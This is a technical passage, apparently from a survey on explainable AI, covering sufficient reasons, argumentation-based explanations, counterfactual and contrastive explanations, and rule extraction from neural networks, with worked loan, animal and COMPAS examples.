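Checking the whole input space is rarely practical, since 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) recall that testing whether a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete, or as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in every case. With a black-box classifier, the only general test is to try every input.

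The usual remedy is to look only at a sample of inputs and count a set of feature values as sufficient if every input in the sample that contains it gets the same class. For m inputs with n features, testing a set then takes time proportional to mn, and finding a minimal set takes time proportional to mn². But reasons found this way can conflict. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a mouse is classified as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is classified as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so at least one of these reasons is not sufficient.

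In Amgoud's main example, a classifier predicts whether each of seven people will go hiking. Three are on vacation, have no meeting and go hiking. The other four are not on vacation, have a meeting and stay at home. The sample yields five arguments:

- On vacation, so hiking.
- No meeting, so hiking.
- Not on vacation, so not hiking.
- Has a meeting, so not hiking.
- Going to a concert but not to an exhibition, so not hiking.

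"On vacation" conflicts with "has a meeting", because someone could have a meeting while on vacation. "No meeting" conflicts with "not on vacation" in the same way, and the concert argument conflicts with both arguments for hiking. There are four maximal conflict-free sets of arguments. Amgoud first proposed accepting only the arguments that belong to all of these sets, but no argument here belongs to all four, so nobody gets an explanation.

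One of the four sets uses vacations to explain all seven predictions, and another uses meetings. The sample cannot show which explanation is right, because the two features always vary together.

### Abduction and argumentation

Sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations, after abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to something that would account for it. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) defines an abductive explanation of an observation O, given a theory T, as a set of statements H that is consistent with T and together with T implies O. For a sufficient reason, T is the classifier, O is the output and H is a set of feature values. Abduction usually proposes hypotheses about things nobody has observed, whereas a sufficient reason consists of facts already known.

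In argumentation, the arguments for a claim must not only imply it but also defend it against counterarguments. Kakas and Michael regard abduction and argumentation as complementary. Abduction generates explanations and supplies assumptions that an argument needs, while argumentation gives reasons for preferring one explanation to another.

Kakas and Michael illustrate this with a bag of beans. If every bean so far has been white, "beans from this bag are white" is a useful argument but not a certain rule. A more specific argument, such as "small beans from this bag are black", can override it. If there is also an argument that wrinkled beans are green, a small wrinkled bean creates a dilemma, and the system can only offer both predictions with their reasons. They suggest using such dilemmas to decide what data to collect next.

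The hiking example is a dilemma of this kind, and it is easy to make progress on it by running the classifier on a person who is on vacation and has a meeting. If the classifier predicts hiking, then having a meeting does not guarantee staying at home, and if it predicts staying at home, then being on vacation does not guarantee hiking.

### What an explainer can guarantee

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, set out ten axioms for methods that explain a classifier's classes in general, rather than individual cases. Four of them are enough to single out one method:

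- Feasibility: every reason for a class occurs in at least one input of that class.
- Representativity: every input of a class contains at least one reason for the class.
- Irreducibility: no reason contains an unnecessary value.
- Coherence: reasons for different classes are never compatible.

Only the method that returns every minimal sufficient reason satisfies all four. Its reasons must be sufficient. Suppose a reason for approval also occurred in a refused applicant's data. By representativity, that data would also contain a reason for refusal. The two reasons would then be compatible, which would violate coherence.

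This method satisfies every axiom except coreness, which restricts a reason to values shared by all inputs in the class. An explainer that satisfies coreness gives necessary conditions instead of sufficient ones. Under the loan rule, it would give income as the reason for approvals and nothing for refusals, since the five refused combinations have no value in common. Coreness also conflicts with exhaustivity, the requirement to mention every relevant value, because a value can be relevant without being necessary, as savings are for approval.

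Explanations from a sample satisfy only four of the ten axioms and violate the others, including coherence. Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat these explanations as an abstraction of LIME and Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a short rule.

*Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) proves that no method of choosing among the minimal reasons from a sample can guarantee both that every case has an explanation and that the explanations are coherent. In one of the paper's examples, with seven cases and three classes, no conflict-free set of arguments covers more than six cases.

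They use argumentation to make the compromise. Their method builds the graph of sample-based arguments and finds its stable extensions, which are the maximal conflict-free sets here because all attacks are mutual. It then selects the best extensions by some criterion and accepts the arguments they all share. In the hiking example, selecting the extension with the most arguments gives explanations for the four people who stay at home but for none of the hikers. Selecting the extensions that cover the most people leaves a tie between vacations and meetings, which share no arguments, so nobody gets an explanation.

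The table shows the percentage of cases that each criterion explained on five datasets.

| Extensions selected | Adult | Diabetes | Titanic | Recidivism | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most arguments | 40 | 60 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Most cases covered | 14 | 36 | 81 | 96 | 42 |
| Most classes covered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting extensions is more useful than accepting only arguments that have no attacker. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier also measured how many arguments had no attacker. Even when the sample contained half of all possible inputs, the share was at most 3.5% on every dataset. With 87.5% of the inputs, it was between 16% and 42%.

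An unattacked argument can be false, although they treat it as correct. Suppose a sample from the lender contains only two applicants, one with an income and savings, who got the loan, and one with only an income, who did not. The sample gives two arguments, "savings, so approve" and "no savings, so refuse". They do not conflict, yet both are false, because the lender's rule refuses someone who has savings but no income, and approves someone who has an income and a guarantor but no savings. A true argument can also have a false attacker. The figures therefore measure how often sample-based reasons conflict, not how often they are wrong. The size of an extension is also not evidence about how the classifier works.

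The impossibility result also depends on requiring minimal reasons. An explanation that cites every feature value of the case always exists and never conflicts with another, but it is useless. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) looks for better options among reasons that need not be minimal, and introduces the first broad family of explainers that guarantee both existence and global consistency, including one that runs in polynomial time.

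### Sufficient and necessary arguments in a graph

Sufficiency has a different meaning in explanations of why an argument is accepted. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) defines a set of arguments as sufficient for a topic argument if the set is relevant to that argument, contains no conflict and defends the argument against all its direct and indirect attackers. An argument is necessary if it is relevant to the topic argument and belongs to every admissible set that contains the topic argument.

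In the loan graph, the minimal sufficient sets are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, the same two that the dispute trees use. Income is the only necessary argument. The sufficient sets match the classifier's sufficient reasons because, for each objection, the facts that answer it form a flipping set. Choosing a reply to every objection, as a defense of approval must, is therefore the same as choosing a hitting set.

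The same construction works for any classifier with finitely many features. The graph contains one objection to the output for each flipping set, and every fact in that set attacks the objection. By the hitting-set duality, the minimal defences of the output are exactly its sufficient reasons. This answers Čyras and colleagues' question about whether logic-based explanations can be obtained from argument graphs. But someone has to find all the flipping sets before drawing the graph, so the graph presents known information as a debate and does not make the reasons easier to compute.

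Some graphs of a decision lack this property. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a recent default, and our applicant has none. If the graph leaves out facts that do not apply, {income, savings} is still sufficient for accepting "approve", but not for the classifier's output, because an applicant with those two facts and a default would be refused. The classifier's sufficient reason also includes "no recent default". Sufficiency in a graph accounts only for the attackers in the graph, while sufficiency for an output must hold for every possible value of the other features.

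A graph can also contain sufficient sets for opposite conclusions. In the Nixon diamond, the argument that Nixon is a pacifist and the argument that he is not attack each other, so each defends itself. By Borg and Bex's definition, each is sufficient for its own acceptance under preferred extensions. By contrast, a classifier's sufficient reasons for different classes can never apply to the same case.

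Borg and Bex define the same notions for arguments that fail. An argument is necessary for the failure if removing it would make the topic argument acceptable. If an applicant has no income, savings or guarantor, either objection is sufficient to defeat approval, but neither is necessary because the other would remain. In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (2024), they extend this to arguments with explicit premises. If two attackers rely on the same premise, that premise can be necessary for the failure even though neither attacker is. They illustrate the approach with an argumentation system that the Netherlands Police use.

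A method can also be designed to combine the two kinds of sufficiency. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes an approach that turns features, rules and classes into arguments, so that finding sufficient and necessary reasons for a classification reduces to finding them in the argument graph.

### Constraints between features

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring the impossible combinations can shorten reasons but also produce redundant ones. In one example, a classifier gives a positive output to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both sufficient reasons, but the second is redundant because everyone it applies to is also a woman.

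The number of redundant reasons can be enormous. Suppose a classifier outputs the value of its 21st feature, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all the features are 1, any ten of those 20 form a sufficient reason, which makes 184,756 reasons in addition to the obvious one, the 21st feature itself.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another sufficient reason covers everything it covers and more. This leaves only the 21st feature. Testing a reason this way is in general even harder than testing sufficiency. Working from a sample makes it feasible but loses coherence.

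Coverage does not always restore a feature that a rule checks. If everyone with savings also had an income, savings alone would guarantee approval under the loan rule. {Savings} and {income, savings} would then cover the same applicants, so a preference for short reasons would keep {savings}. That explanation would be correct for every possible applicant, but it would omit income, even though the rule checks it.

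### Turning reasons into scores

A case may have too many sufficient reasons to list. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives three ways to combine them into one score per feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index sums over the same reasons but gives a reason with k features a weight of 1/k. The responsibility index is the largest of these weights. For the loan rule, the table compares the three indices with the Shapley scores from the earlier section in which a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise.

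| Score | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley (guarantee) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The responsibility index fails to show that income matters most. The Holler-Packel index has a similar weakness in Biradar and colleagues' example, where a lender approves anyone who has a high credit score, has a large bank balance, or is over 20 and borrowing for education. For an applicant who meets every condition, the index gives age and credit the same score, although good credit is enough for approval by itself and age is not. The other two indices give credit a score of 1 and age a score of 0.5.

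All three indices give a score of 0 to any feature that belongs to no sufficient reason, which SHAP does not guarantee. Biradar and colleagues report that the indices also resist manipulations that fool SHAP and LIME. They say the Shapley value does not aggregate sufficient reasons. This is true of ordinary SHAP scores, which depend on average outputs. But the Shapley scores in the table depend only on the sufficient reasons, because a set of features guarantees the output exactly when it contains a sufficient reason.

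The scores differ mainly in whether they account for alternatives to a feature. If the lender stopped accepting guarantors, {income, savings} would be the only sufficient reason, and the Shapley score for savings would rise from 0.167 to 0.5. The other three scores for savings would stay the same, because they depend only on the reasons that include savings, as Biradar and colleagues' axioms require. Someone who thinks that savings matter less when a guarantor could replace them has grounds to prefer the Shapley score.

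Like ordinary SHAP scores, the Deegan-Packel scores and these Shapley scores can be the same for different rules. An applicant with all three facts would get the same scores from a lender who approves anyone who has either an income or both savings and a guarantor.

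## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the outcome to be different, such as what would have to change for a lender to approve a loan it refused. Contrastive explanations give the reason a system produced one outcome rather than another. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the logical literature often uses "contrastive" for flipping sets, which are about change.

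The animal example shows how contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ. Stripes are the reason the system answers "zebra" rather than "horse", since both animals are herbivores. But no change to the strengths of the two features would make "horse" win. Even if the strength of stripes falls to 0, "horse" only ties with "zebra".

### Changing an input and changing a graph

An input counterfactual is usually the solution to a small optimisation problem. Given a model f, an input x and a desired output y, it is the input x′ that

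minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y,

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, cite a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell for this approach. If d counts the facts that change, a loan applicant with only an income has two closest counterfactuals, one with savings and one with a guarantor.

An argument graph has more parts to change, since one can remove an argument or an attack, or alter a base score. Only some of these changes correspond to anything the applicant could do. In the loan graph, removing "income" corresponds to losing one's income, because the graph agrees with the lender's rule for every combination of facts. Removing the objection "nothing backs the loan" corresponds to the lender dropping a requirement. This may interest someone who wants to challenge the policy, but an applicant can't use it as advice.

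The same distinction applies to Potyka's translation of neural networks. Changing the base score of an input argument changes the network's input, but changing any other base score changes a bias, and therefore the network itself.

The graph must also remain correct after the input changes. The reinforcement test from the earlier section gives a separate graph for each input. For the applicant with all three facts, the only relation in the graph is the support from income. Someone who used that graph to predict the effect of losing both the savings and the guarantor would wrongly expect approval.

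The animal graph has a different gap, the lack of a "no stripes" argument. Most people would take a plain coat as strong evidence against a zebra, but lowering stripes to 0 in the graph only removes a reason for zebra and a reason against horse, so the two classes tie. The loan graph avoids this problem because its objections are always present and take effect unless another argument counters them.

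When a graph records a debate, a change to the graph can correspond to a real event, such as a witness withdrawing a claim or new evidence making it less credible. Sakama introduced counterfactual problems to argumentation in 2014, asking what else would follow if people rejected an argument they now accept. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) adds semifactuals, which are roughly the largest changes that don't affect the outcome. For the applicant with all three facts, one semifactual is "even without your savings, you would have got the loan".

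### CE-QArg

Yin and colleagues illustrate their method with a more detailed loan graph. "High salary" supports "approve", and "risk of layoffs" attacks "high salary". "Poor credit score" attacks "approve", and "late payments" supports "poor credit score". The bank approves the loan if "approve" has a strength of at least 0.5 under DF-QuAD. The last column of the table gives the highest strength "approve" can reach if only that row's base score changes.

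| Argument | Base score | Final strength | Shapley-based score | Best result from this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.165 | – | 0.33 |
| High salary | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0975 | 0.27 |
| Risk of layoffs | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.0525 | 0.27 |
| Poor credit score | 0.6 | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.345 |
| Late payments | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.245 |

(The Shapley-based scores come from the paper's supplement. The main text swaps those for layoffs and late payments.)

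The attribution scores show that the poor credit score is the main obstacle, but not how the applicant could overcome it. Lowering the base score of this argument to 0 would not secure the loan, because the late payments would still give it a strength of 0.4. Deleting the argument, however, would raise approval to 0.545 and secure the loan.

Yin and colleagues define a counterfactual as a new set of base scores that gives the topic argument a desired strength. They distinguish three versions of the problem. The strong version requires exactly the desired strength, the weak version requires the topic argument to reach or pass it, and the δ-approximate version allows it to overshoot by at most δ. In a graph without cycles, all three can be solved trivially under the usual semantics by setting the topic argument's base score to the desired strength and every other base score to 0. This solution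 is useless as an explanation because it only tells the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if it had been willing to from the start and had considered nothing else.

CE-QArg looks for a smaller change. To raise the topic argument's strength, it works as follows:

1. Find the polarity of every other argument. An argument is positive if every path from it to the topic argument contains an even number of attacks, negative if every path contains an odd number, neutral if there is no path, and unknown if there are paths of both sorts.
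2. Give each argument a priority of 1 divided by the length of its shortest path to the topic argument. The topic argument itself gets a priority above 1.
3. Raise the base scores of positive arguments and lower those of negative ones. Each moves by a small step multiplied by its priority, and stays between 0 and 1.
4. For an argument of unknown polarity, change its base score by a small amount h and calculate (new strength of the topic − old strength)/h. Raise the base score if the result is positive and lower it if the result is negative.
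5. Repeat until the topic argument reaches the desired strength.

Arguments of unknown polarity need this extra treatment because raising their base scores can help up to a point and then do harm, or the reverse. The earlier argument that supports others on both sides of a dispute is one such case.

In the bank's graph, "high salary" is positive and the other three arguments are negative. Suppose the base score of "approve" stays at 0.5 and the step is 0.01. After 41 rounds, "high salary" has risen to 0.71 and "poor credit score" has fallen to 0.19. "Risk of layoffs" and "late payments" are twice as far from the topic argument, so they move half as fast and end at 0.495 and 0.195. "Approve" now has a strength of 0.505.

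The solution from CE-QArg changes the base scores by 1.23 in total. Lowering poor credit score to 0 and late payments to 0.09 would also be enough, with a total change of only 0.91. By straight-line distance, however, the CE-QArg solution is the smaller change, at 0.65 compared with 0.68 for the alternative. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the measure. An applicant might well prefer to work on two things instead of four, whichever measure is used.

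If the base score of "approve" can change too, raising it to 1 and lowering that of "poor credit score" to 0.3 gives an even smaller total change, 0.8. But most of that change is to the bank's initial attitude. Even the changes that concern the applicant are hard to act on, because the example does not specify what salary corresponds to a base score of 0.71.

Yin and colleagues tested CE-QArg on random graphs with quadratic energy semantics, allowing an overshoot of 0.1. On binary trees of depth 7, a baseline without priority or polarity changed the base scores by 16.52 in total and took 1.52 seconds. Adding only priority reduced the change to 4.04, and adding only polarity reduced the time to 0.02 seconds. The full method changed the scores by 4.33 and took 0.01 seconds. On graphs with cycles and 100 arguments, the baseline reached the target in 78% of cases and the full method in all of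 them. A tree with 21,845 arguments took 36 seconds.

They also shifted all the base scores by the same small amount, and the counterfactual moved roughly in proportion. This matters for fairness, since similar applicants should get similar advice. The experiments show that both parts of the method are useful, but they compare the method only with reduced versions of itself and do not measure how far its solutions are from the smallest possible change.

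### Changing a ranking

Often the strength of a single argument matters less than which of several options ranks highest. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a desired ranking of the topic arguments and a set of mutable arguments, whose base scores may change. A strength change explanation assigns new base scores to one or more mutable arguments so that the final strengths of the topic arguments have the desired order. Its cost is the sum of the absolute changes in base scores.

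Choosing which arguments are mutable can exclude changes that nobody could make. In the animal graph, suppose only stripes and herbivore are mutable and the desired ranking puts horse above zebra. Zebra has every supporter that horse has and no attackers, and their base scores are equal. Kampik and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, Euler-based and quadratic energy semantics, an argument in zebra's position can never be weaker than one in horse's, so no strength change explanation exists, whatever the strengths of the features.

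If the base score of horse is mutable, raising it above 0.875 is enough, but this changes the classifier rather than the animal being classified. There is also no smallest solution, because for any value above 0.875, a smaller one still works. Kampik and colleagues allow for this by calling an explanation ε-approximate if no other explanation requires a change that is smaller by more than ε.

Their definition covers the strong counterfactual problem as a special case. For example, to give an argument a strength of exactly 0.6, one adds an unconnected argument with a base score of 0.6 and requires the two to be equally strong.

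Kampik and colleagues then searched for explanations in random graphs arranged in layers like a neural network, with the topic arguments in the last layer. Every argument in one layer attacks or supports every argument in the next. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the base scores in the direction that most reduces violations of the desired ranking. The table shows how often the search succeeded within 100 steps under DF-QuAD, over 100 graphs of each shape.

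| Arguments per layer | First layer mutable | Intermediate layers mutable | All layers mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The near-perfect results in the last column are unsurprising because a solution always exists when everything is mutable. One can give the topic arguments base scores in the desired order and set all the other base scores to 0. If such a graph represented a neural network, the first layer would hold the input features, the only part a person could change from outside. The search almost never succeeded when only that layer was mutable.

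A failed search does not prove that no solution exists, and the density of the graphs probably made the task harder. An argument in the third layer has 32 or 64 arguments acting on it, about half of them attackers. Under DF-QuAD, 16 attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.99998, and so do 16 supporters, so the two sides cancel and the argument keeps nearly its base score. Changes in the first layer then have little effect on the last. This may not fully explain the failures, since results with the other two semantics were broadly similar. Unlike a random graph, a real classifier has been trained to make its outputs depend on its inputs, so the figures are not evidence that input counterfactuals are rare for real classifiers. They do show that a high success rate means little unless we know which arguments the search could change.

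### Explaining a change that has already happened

When new information causes a system to reverse its recommendation, users will want to know which part of that information was responsible. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024) compare a graph before and after an update. They look for the explanation among the changes that were made, while CE-QArg searches through hypothetical changes.

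In their example, an agent decides whether to buy or sell a commodity. For simplicity, an argument's final strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers, with no upper limit. "Buy" has a base score of 1 and "sell" has 5. A market condition, called *a*, has a base score of 1 and supports buying and attacks selling. The final strengths are 2 for "buy" and 4 for "sell", so the agent sells.

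The update raises the base score of a to 2 and adds two arguments. Argument e has a base score of 3 and attacks selling, while argument d has a base score of 1, attacks a and supports e. Now a has a strength of 2 − 1 = 1 and e has 3 + 1 = 4. The agent buys because "buy" has a strength of 1 + 1 = 2 and "sell" has 5 − 1 − 4 = 0.

- A set of changes is a sufficient explanation if making only those changes would already alter the ranking. The change to a is sufficient, because it alone produces a tie at 3. Adding e is also sufficient, because it alone makes buying win by 2 to 1.
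- A sufficient set is a counterfactual explanation if undoing it, while keeping the other changes, would restore the old ranking. Undoing e makes selling win again by 4 to 2. Undoing the change to a produces a tie at 1, so only e qualifies.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest sufficient set that shares a member with every sufficient set, much like a hitting set. Here it consists of a and e together.

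Kampik and colleagues prove that such explanations exist exactly when the update has changed the ranking. "Sufficient" is weaker here than it is for a classifier, where a sufficient set of facts about the applicant stays sufficient when more are added. The change to a is sufficient by itself but not together with the addition of d, because the two cancel out and selling stays ahead.

The definition also treats a tie as a change of ranking. The change to a may therefore count as an explanation of why the agent switched to buying, although that change alone would have left the agent undecided. Of the individual changes, only adding e would have made the agent buy.

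### Reasons that separate two outcomes

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed in 1990 that an explanation of "why P rather than Q" should satisfy a difference condition. As Yin and colleagues put it in their 2026 paper, the explanation should give the reasons that distinguish P from Q, not every reason for P. P is called the fact and Q the foil. The same fact can need different explanations for different foils. For example, stripes explain why an animal is a zebra rather than a horse, while being a herbivore explains why it is a zebra rather than a tiger.

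*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) applies this idea to graphs that contain only attacks. A contrastive explanation consists of the arguments that both defend the fact and defeat the foil. For the loan graph, the full explanation of approval contains income, savings and guarantor. If the foil is the objection "there is no income", the contrastive explanation is income. If the foil is "nothing backs the loan", it is savings and guarantor, although either would have been enough.

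Their example is a simplified version of a system that helps the Netherlands Police identify fraudulent webshops. A complaint leads to an investigation unless someone has retracted the complaint, but this exception does not apply if the police already know the shop's owner. After an investigation, a suspicious web address makes the shop fraudulent unless the address is on the trade register, but this exception does not apply if the registration was recently withdrawn. The full explanation of "fraudulent" cites both the known owner and the withdrawn registration. If someone asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than exempt because of the retracted complaint, the answer cites only the known owner.

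Choosing a foil shortens the explanation, but people often leave the foil unstated. Borg and Bex suggest using all the arguments that directly attack the fact. They consider this an advantage of argument graphs, since the conflicts are explicit and can supply a foil automatically. However, this default doesn't shorten the explanation when the fact is an accepted argument. Every argument that defends the fact does so by helping to defeat one of its direct attackers, so it belongs to both sets and the answer is always the full explanation. In the webshop example, the explanation with the default foil again includes both the owner and the registration. Useful foils have to come from the user or the setting, for example from a list of the other diagnoses a doctor is considering.

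Borg and Bex, in *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation* (2022), distinguish several kinds of contrastive question. One distinction, taken from Sokol and Flach, is between "why P given Q?" and "why P despite Q?". Suppose John got a loan and Harry did not. A "given" answer cites something that affected both, such as that John applied first and the bank had only one loan to offer. A "despite" answer cites something that concerns only John, such as his income of more than 100,000. In an argument graph, the "given" answer contains the reasons shared by the explanations of fact and foil, and the "despite" answer contains the remaining reasons for the fact.

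If supporters count as reasons, the "given" and "despite" questions have different answers in the animal example. Stripes answer the "given" question because they explain both why zebra was chosen and why horse was not. Being a herbivore, which Lipton's condition excludes, answers the "despite" question because it supported zebra but played no part in horse's rejection.

The 2022 paper also relaxes the requirement that fact and foil cannot both be true. For example, "Why does John have the disease and Harry not?" is a sensible question even though both men could have had it. The foil may then come from a different extension, and the question becomes why an argument is accepted in one extension and not in another. Combining this choice with the others gives eight types of question, two of which are empty because an argument cannot be both inside and outside the same extension.

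### Subtracting one attribution from another

When arguments have degrees of strength, the difference condition can also take the form of a number. In their 2026 paper, Yin and colleagues define a contrastive attribution function, which scores each argument γ for its effect on the gap between two topic arguments α and β. Write φ_α(γ) for an ordinary attribution score of γ for α, and Φ_{α,β}(γ) for its contrastive score. They consider contrastive scores that depend only on φ_α(γ) and φ_β(γ), and three properties are enough to determine the formula:

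- Antisymmetry: swapping α and β reverses the sign of the contrastive score.
- Calibration: if γ scores 0 for β, its contrastive score equals φ_α(γ).
- Additivity: Φ_{α,β}(γ) = Φ_{α,η}(γ) + Φ_{η,β}(γ) for any third topic argument η.

The proof adds an argument η that has no connection to the rest of the graph. Every other argument then scores 0 for η, so calibration gives Φ_{α,η}(γ) = φ_α(γ). Calibration and antisymmetry together give Φ_{η,β}(γ) = −φ_β(γ). By additivity,

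Φ_{α,β}(γ) = φ_α(γ) − φ_β(γ).

The result holds for the removal-based, gradient-based and Shapley-based scores under all the common semantics. It supports using subtraction, but not independently, since anyone who accepts additivity and calibration has already accepted most of the formula. Additivity also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Ten possible treatments form 45 pairs, but comparing the nine pairs of neighbours in a list is enough to calculate the rest.

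Each Shapley-based score for zebra over horse is the single-outcome score for zebra minus the one for horse, both given in the earlier section. Stripes score 0.1875 for zebra and −0.25 for horse, so their contrastive score is 0.4375. Herbivore scores 0.1875 for zebra and 0.25 for horse, so its contrastive score is −0.0625. The two contrastive scores add up to 0.375, the difference between 0.875 and 0.5. The table compares the three functions.

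| Zebra over horse | Stripes | Herbivore | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-based | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Gradient-based | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shapley-based | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Stripes dominate under all three functions, as the difference condition requires. Herbivore scores below 0, although the condition suggests a score of 0 because herbivore supports both classes equally. The score is negative because DF-QuAD discounts overlapping support. Stripes already support zebra, so being a herbivore adds less to zebra than to horse.

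This small penalty comes from the semantics, not from any fact about animals. Under quadratic energy, the Shapley-based scores are 0.225 for stripes and 0.025 for herbivore, so herbivore counts slightly in favour of zebra instead. Because the sign of a small contrastive score can change with the semantics, it does not mean much.

Yin and colleagues also give a medical example, which they have not validated clinically. Five symptoms support or attack three diagnoses, which support or attack three treatments, and the treatments attack one another. Antiviral therapy has the highest strength at 0.3564, followed by antibiotics at 0.2368. Asthma counts against both treatments, so its contrastive score for antivirals over antibiotics is close to 0. A high white blood cell count has little effect on the score for antivirals but strongly favours antibiotics, so its contrastive score is the most negative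 of the five symptoms.

The scores of the other arguments add up to 0.1123 here, while the gap is 0.1196. The remaining 0.0073 comes from the two treatments attacking each other with slightly different effects. Shapley-based scores always add up to the whole gap once this term is included, but removal-based and gradient-based scores may not.

### Detecting a planted racial bias

Yin and colleagues tested whether contrastive scores can reveal bias in a classifier. They used 5,278 records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States with assessments of their risk of reoffending. Each record has eight features, including race, and a risk label of Low, Medium or High. To create a known bias, they relabeled 70% of the African-American defendants in the Low group as Medium and about 70% of those in the Medium group as High, and left the labels of Caucasian defendants unchanged.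 They then trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons on the altered data, translated it into a QBAF and calculated gradient-based scores.

For one African-American defendant, the model predicted Medium, which was correct under the altered labels, but it would have predicted Low if only the defendant's race had been different. In the ordinary explanation of "Medium", race scored −0.0175, the smallest magnitude of the eight features. In the explanation of "Medium rather than Low", it scored 0.2764, the largest. Yin and colleagues found 141 defendants in the test set whose correct prediction of Medium would change to Low in the same way. Across these cases, the average rank of race by score magnitude improved from 5.16 to 2.62, where 1 is the most important feature, and the average magnitude of its score rose from 0.1424 to 0.4478.

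The example is a good argument for comparing outcomes. Medium is the middle category, and the planted bias moves some people from Low into Medium and others from Medium into High, so the effects of race on the Medium output can cancel out. But a single-outcome explanation of a different output could also have exposed the bias. Since the contrastive score is a difference, the score of race for "Low" must have been −0.0175 − 0.2764 = −0.2939, which is larger in size than the contrastive score.

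The evidence from the 141 cases is weaker than it seems, because Yin and colleagues selected them by changing the race and checking whether the prediction moved from Medium to Low. Race was therefore already known to affect the balance between these two outputs in every case. A high score for race was to be expected, though not guaranteed, since a gradient measures the effect of a small change rather than a complete switch. An auditor who can change the race and rerun the network can also find the bias without calculating any scores. A harder test would include defendants whose predictions do not depend on race, and a network trained without the planted bias, to measure how often contrastive scores wrongly indicate bias.

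The improvement does not depend on argumentation either. Anyone can apply an attribution method to the difference between the Medium and Low outputs (Medium minus Low). With gradients or Shapley values, the result is exactly the difference between the two outputs' separate scores. The scores in this experiment are ordinary input gradients, and calculating them does not require a graph.

Choosing the right foil matters more. If race also pushes this defendant more strongly towards High than towards Medium, race would count against the prediction in an explanation of "Medium rather than High". A reader who saw only that explanation could conclude that race had worked in the defendant's favour.

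## Rules, decision trees and past cases

Exact argument graphs of trained networks are usually too large to read, and compressing them loses information. Surrogate models and example-based explanations do not represent the network's structure. Researchers have built argument graphs for both, using extracted rules or past cases as the arguments.

### Extracted rules as arguments

Rules extracted from a network often contradict one another, because each describes only part of the data. Vilone and Longo (2022), in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, treat these contradictions as attacks. Their method builds a graph in five steps:

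1. Run the network on a dataset and group the inputs by predicted class.
2. Divide each group into dense clusters with a clustering algorithm.
3. Turn each cluster into a rule. Its conditions are the lowest and highest value of every relevant feature in the cluster, and its conclusion is the predicted class.
4. Look for pairs of rules that apply to some of the same inputs but reach different conclusions. If one rule lies entirely inside the other, it is an exception and attacks the wider rule. Otherwise the two attack each other.
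5. Weight each attack by the share of the common inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class, and drop attacks with a weight below 0.55.

Suppose two opposing rules both apply to 50 inputs, and the network puts 30 of these in class S and 20 in class Q. The attack by the rule for S has a weight of 0.6 and stays. The attack by the rule for Q has a weight of 0.4 and disappears.

To classify an input, the method uses only the rules that apply to it. It scores them with the h-categoriser semantics, under which a rule's score falls as its attackers' scores rise, and assigns the class of the highest-scoring rule. If several rules tie for the highest score, it assigns the class that the largest number of them support. If the classes also tie, the input stays undecided.

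The loan rule shows how much the result depends on the clusters. Suppose the data are the eight possible applicants, with the three approved applicants in one cluster and the five refused applicants in another. All the approved applicants have an income but differ in the other two facts, so their rule is "income, so approve". No fact is the same for all five refused applicants, so their rule has no real conditions and refuses everyone. The approval rule is an exception to it, with a weight of 0.75. The graph therefore approves anyone with an income, which is wrong for the applicant who has nothing else.

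If that applicant forms a separate cluster, the method produces three rules: approve anyone with an income, refuse anyone without one, and refuse anyone who has an income but neither savings nor a guarantor. The last rule attacks the first, and the graph classifies all eight applicants correctly. A decision tree needs four rules to do the same, because its rules cannot overlap and it has to list approvals with and without savings separately.

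### Comparison with decision trees

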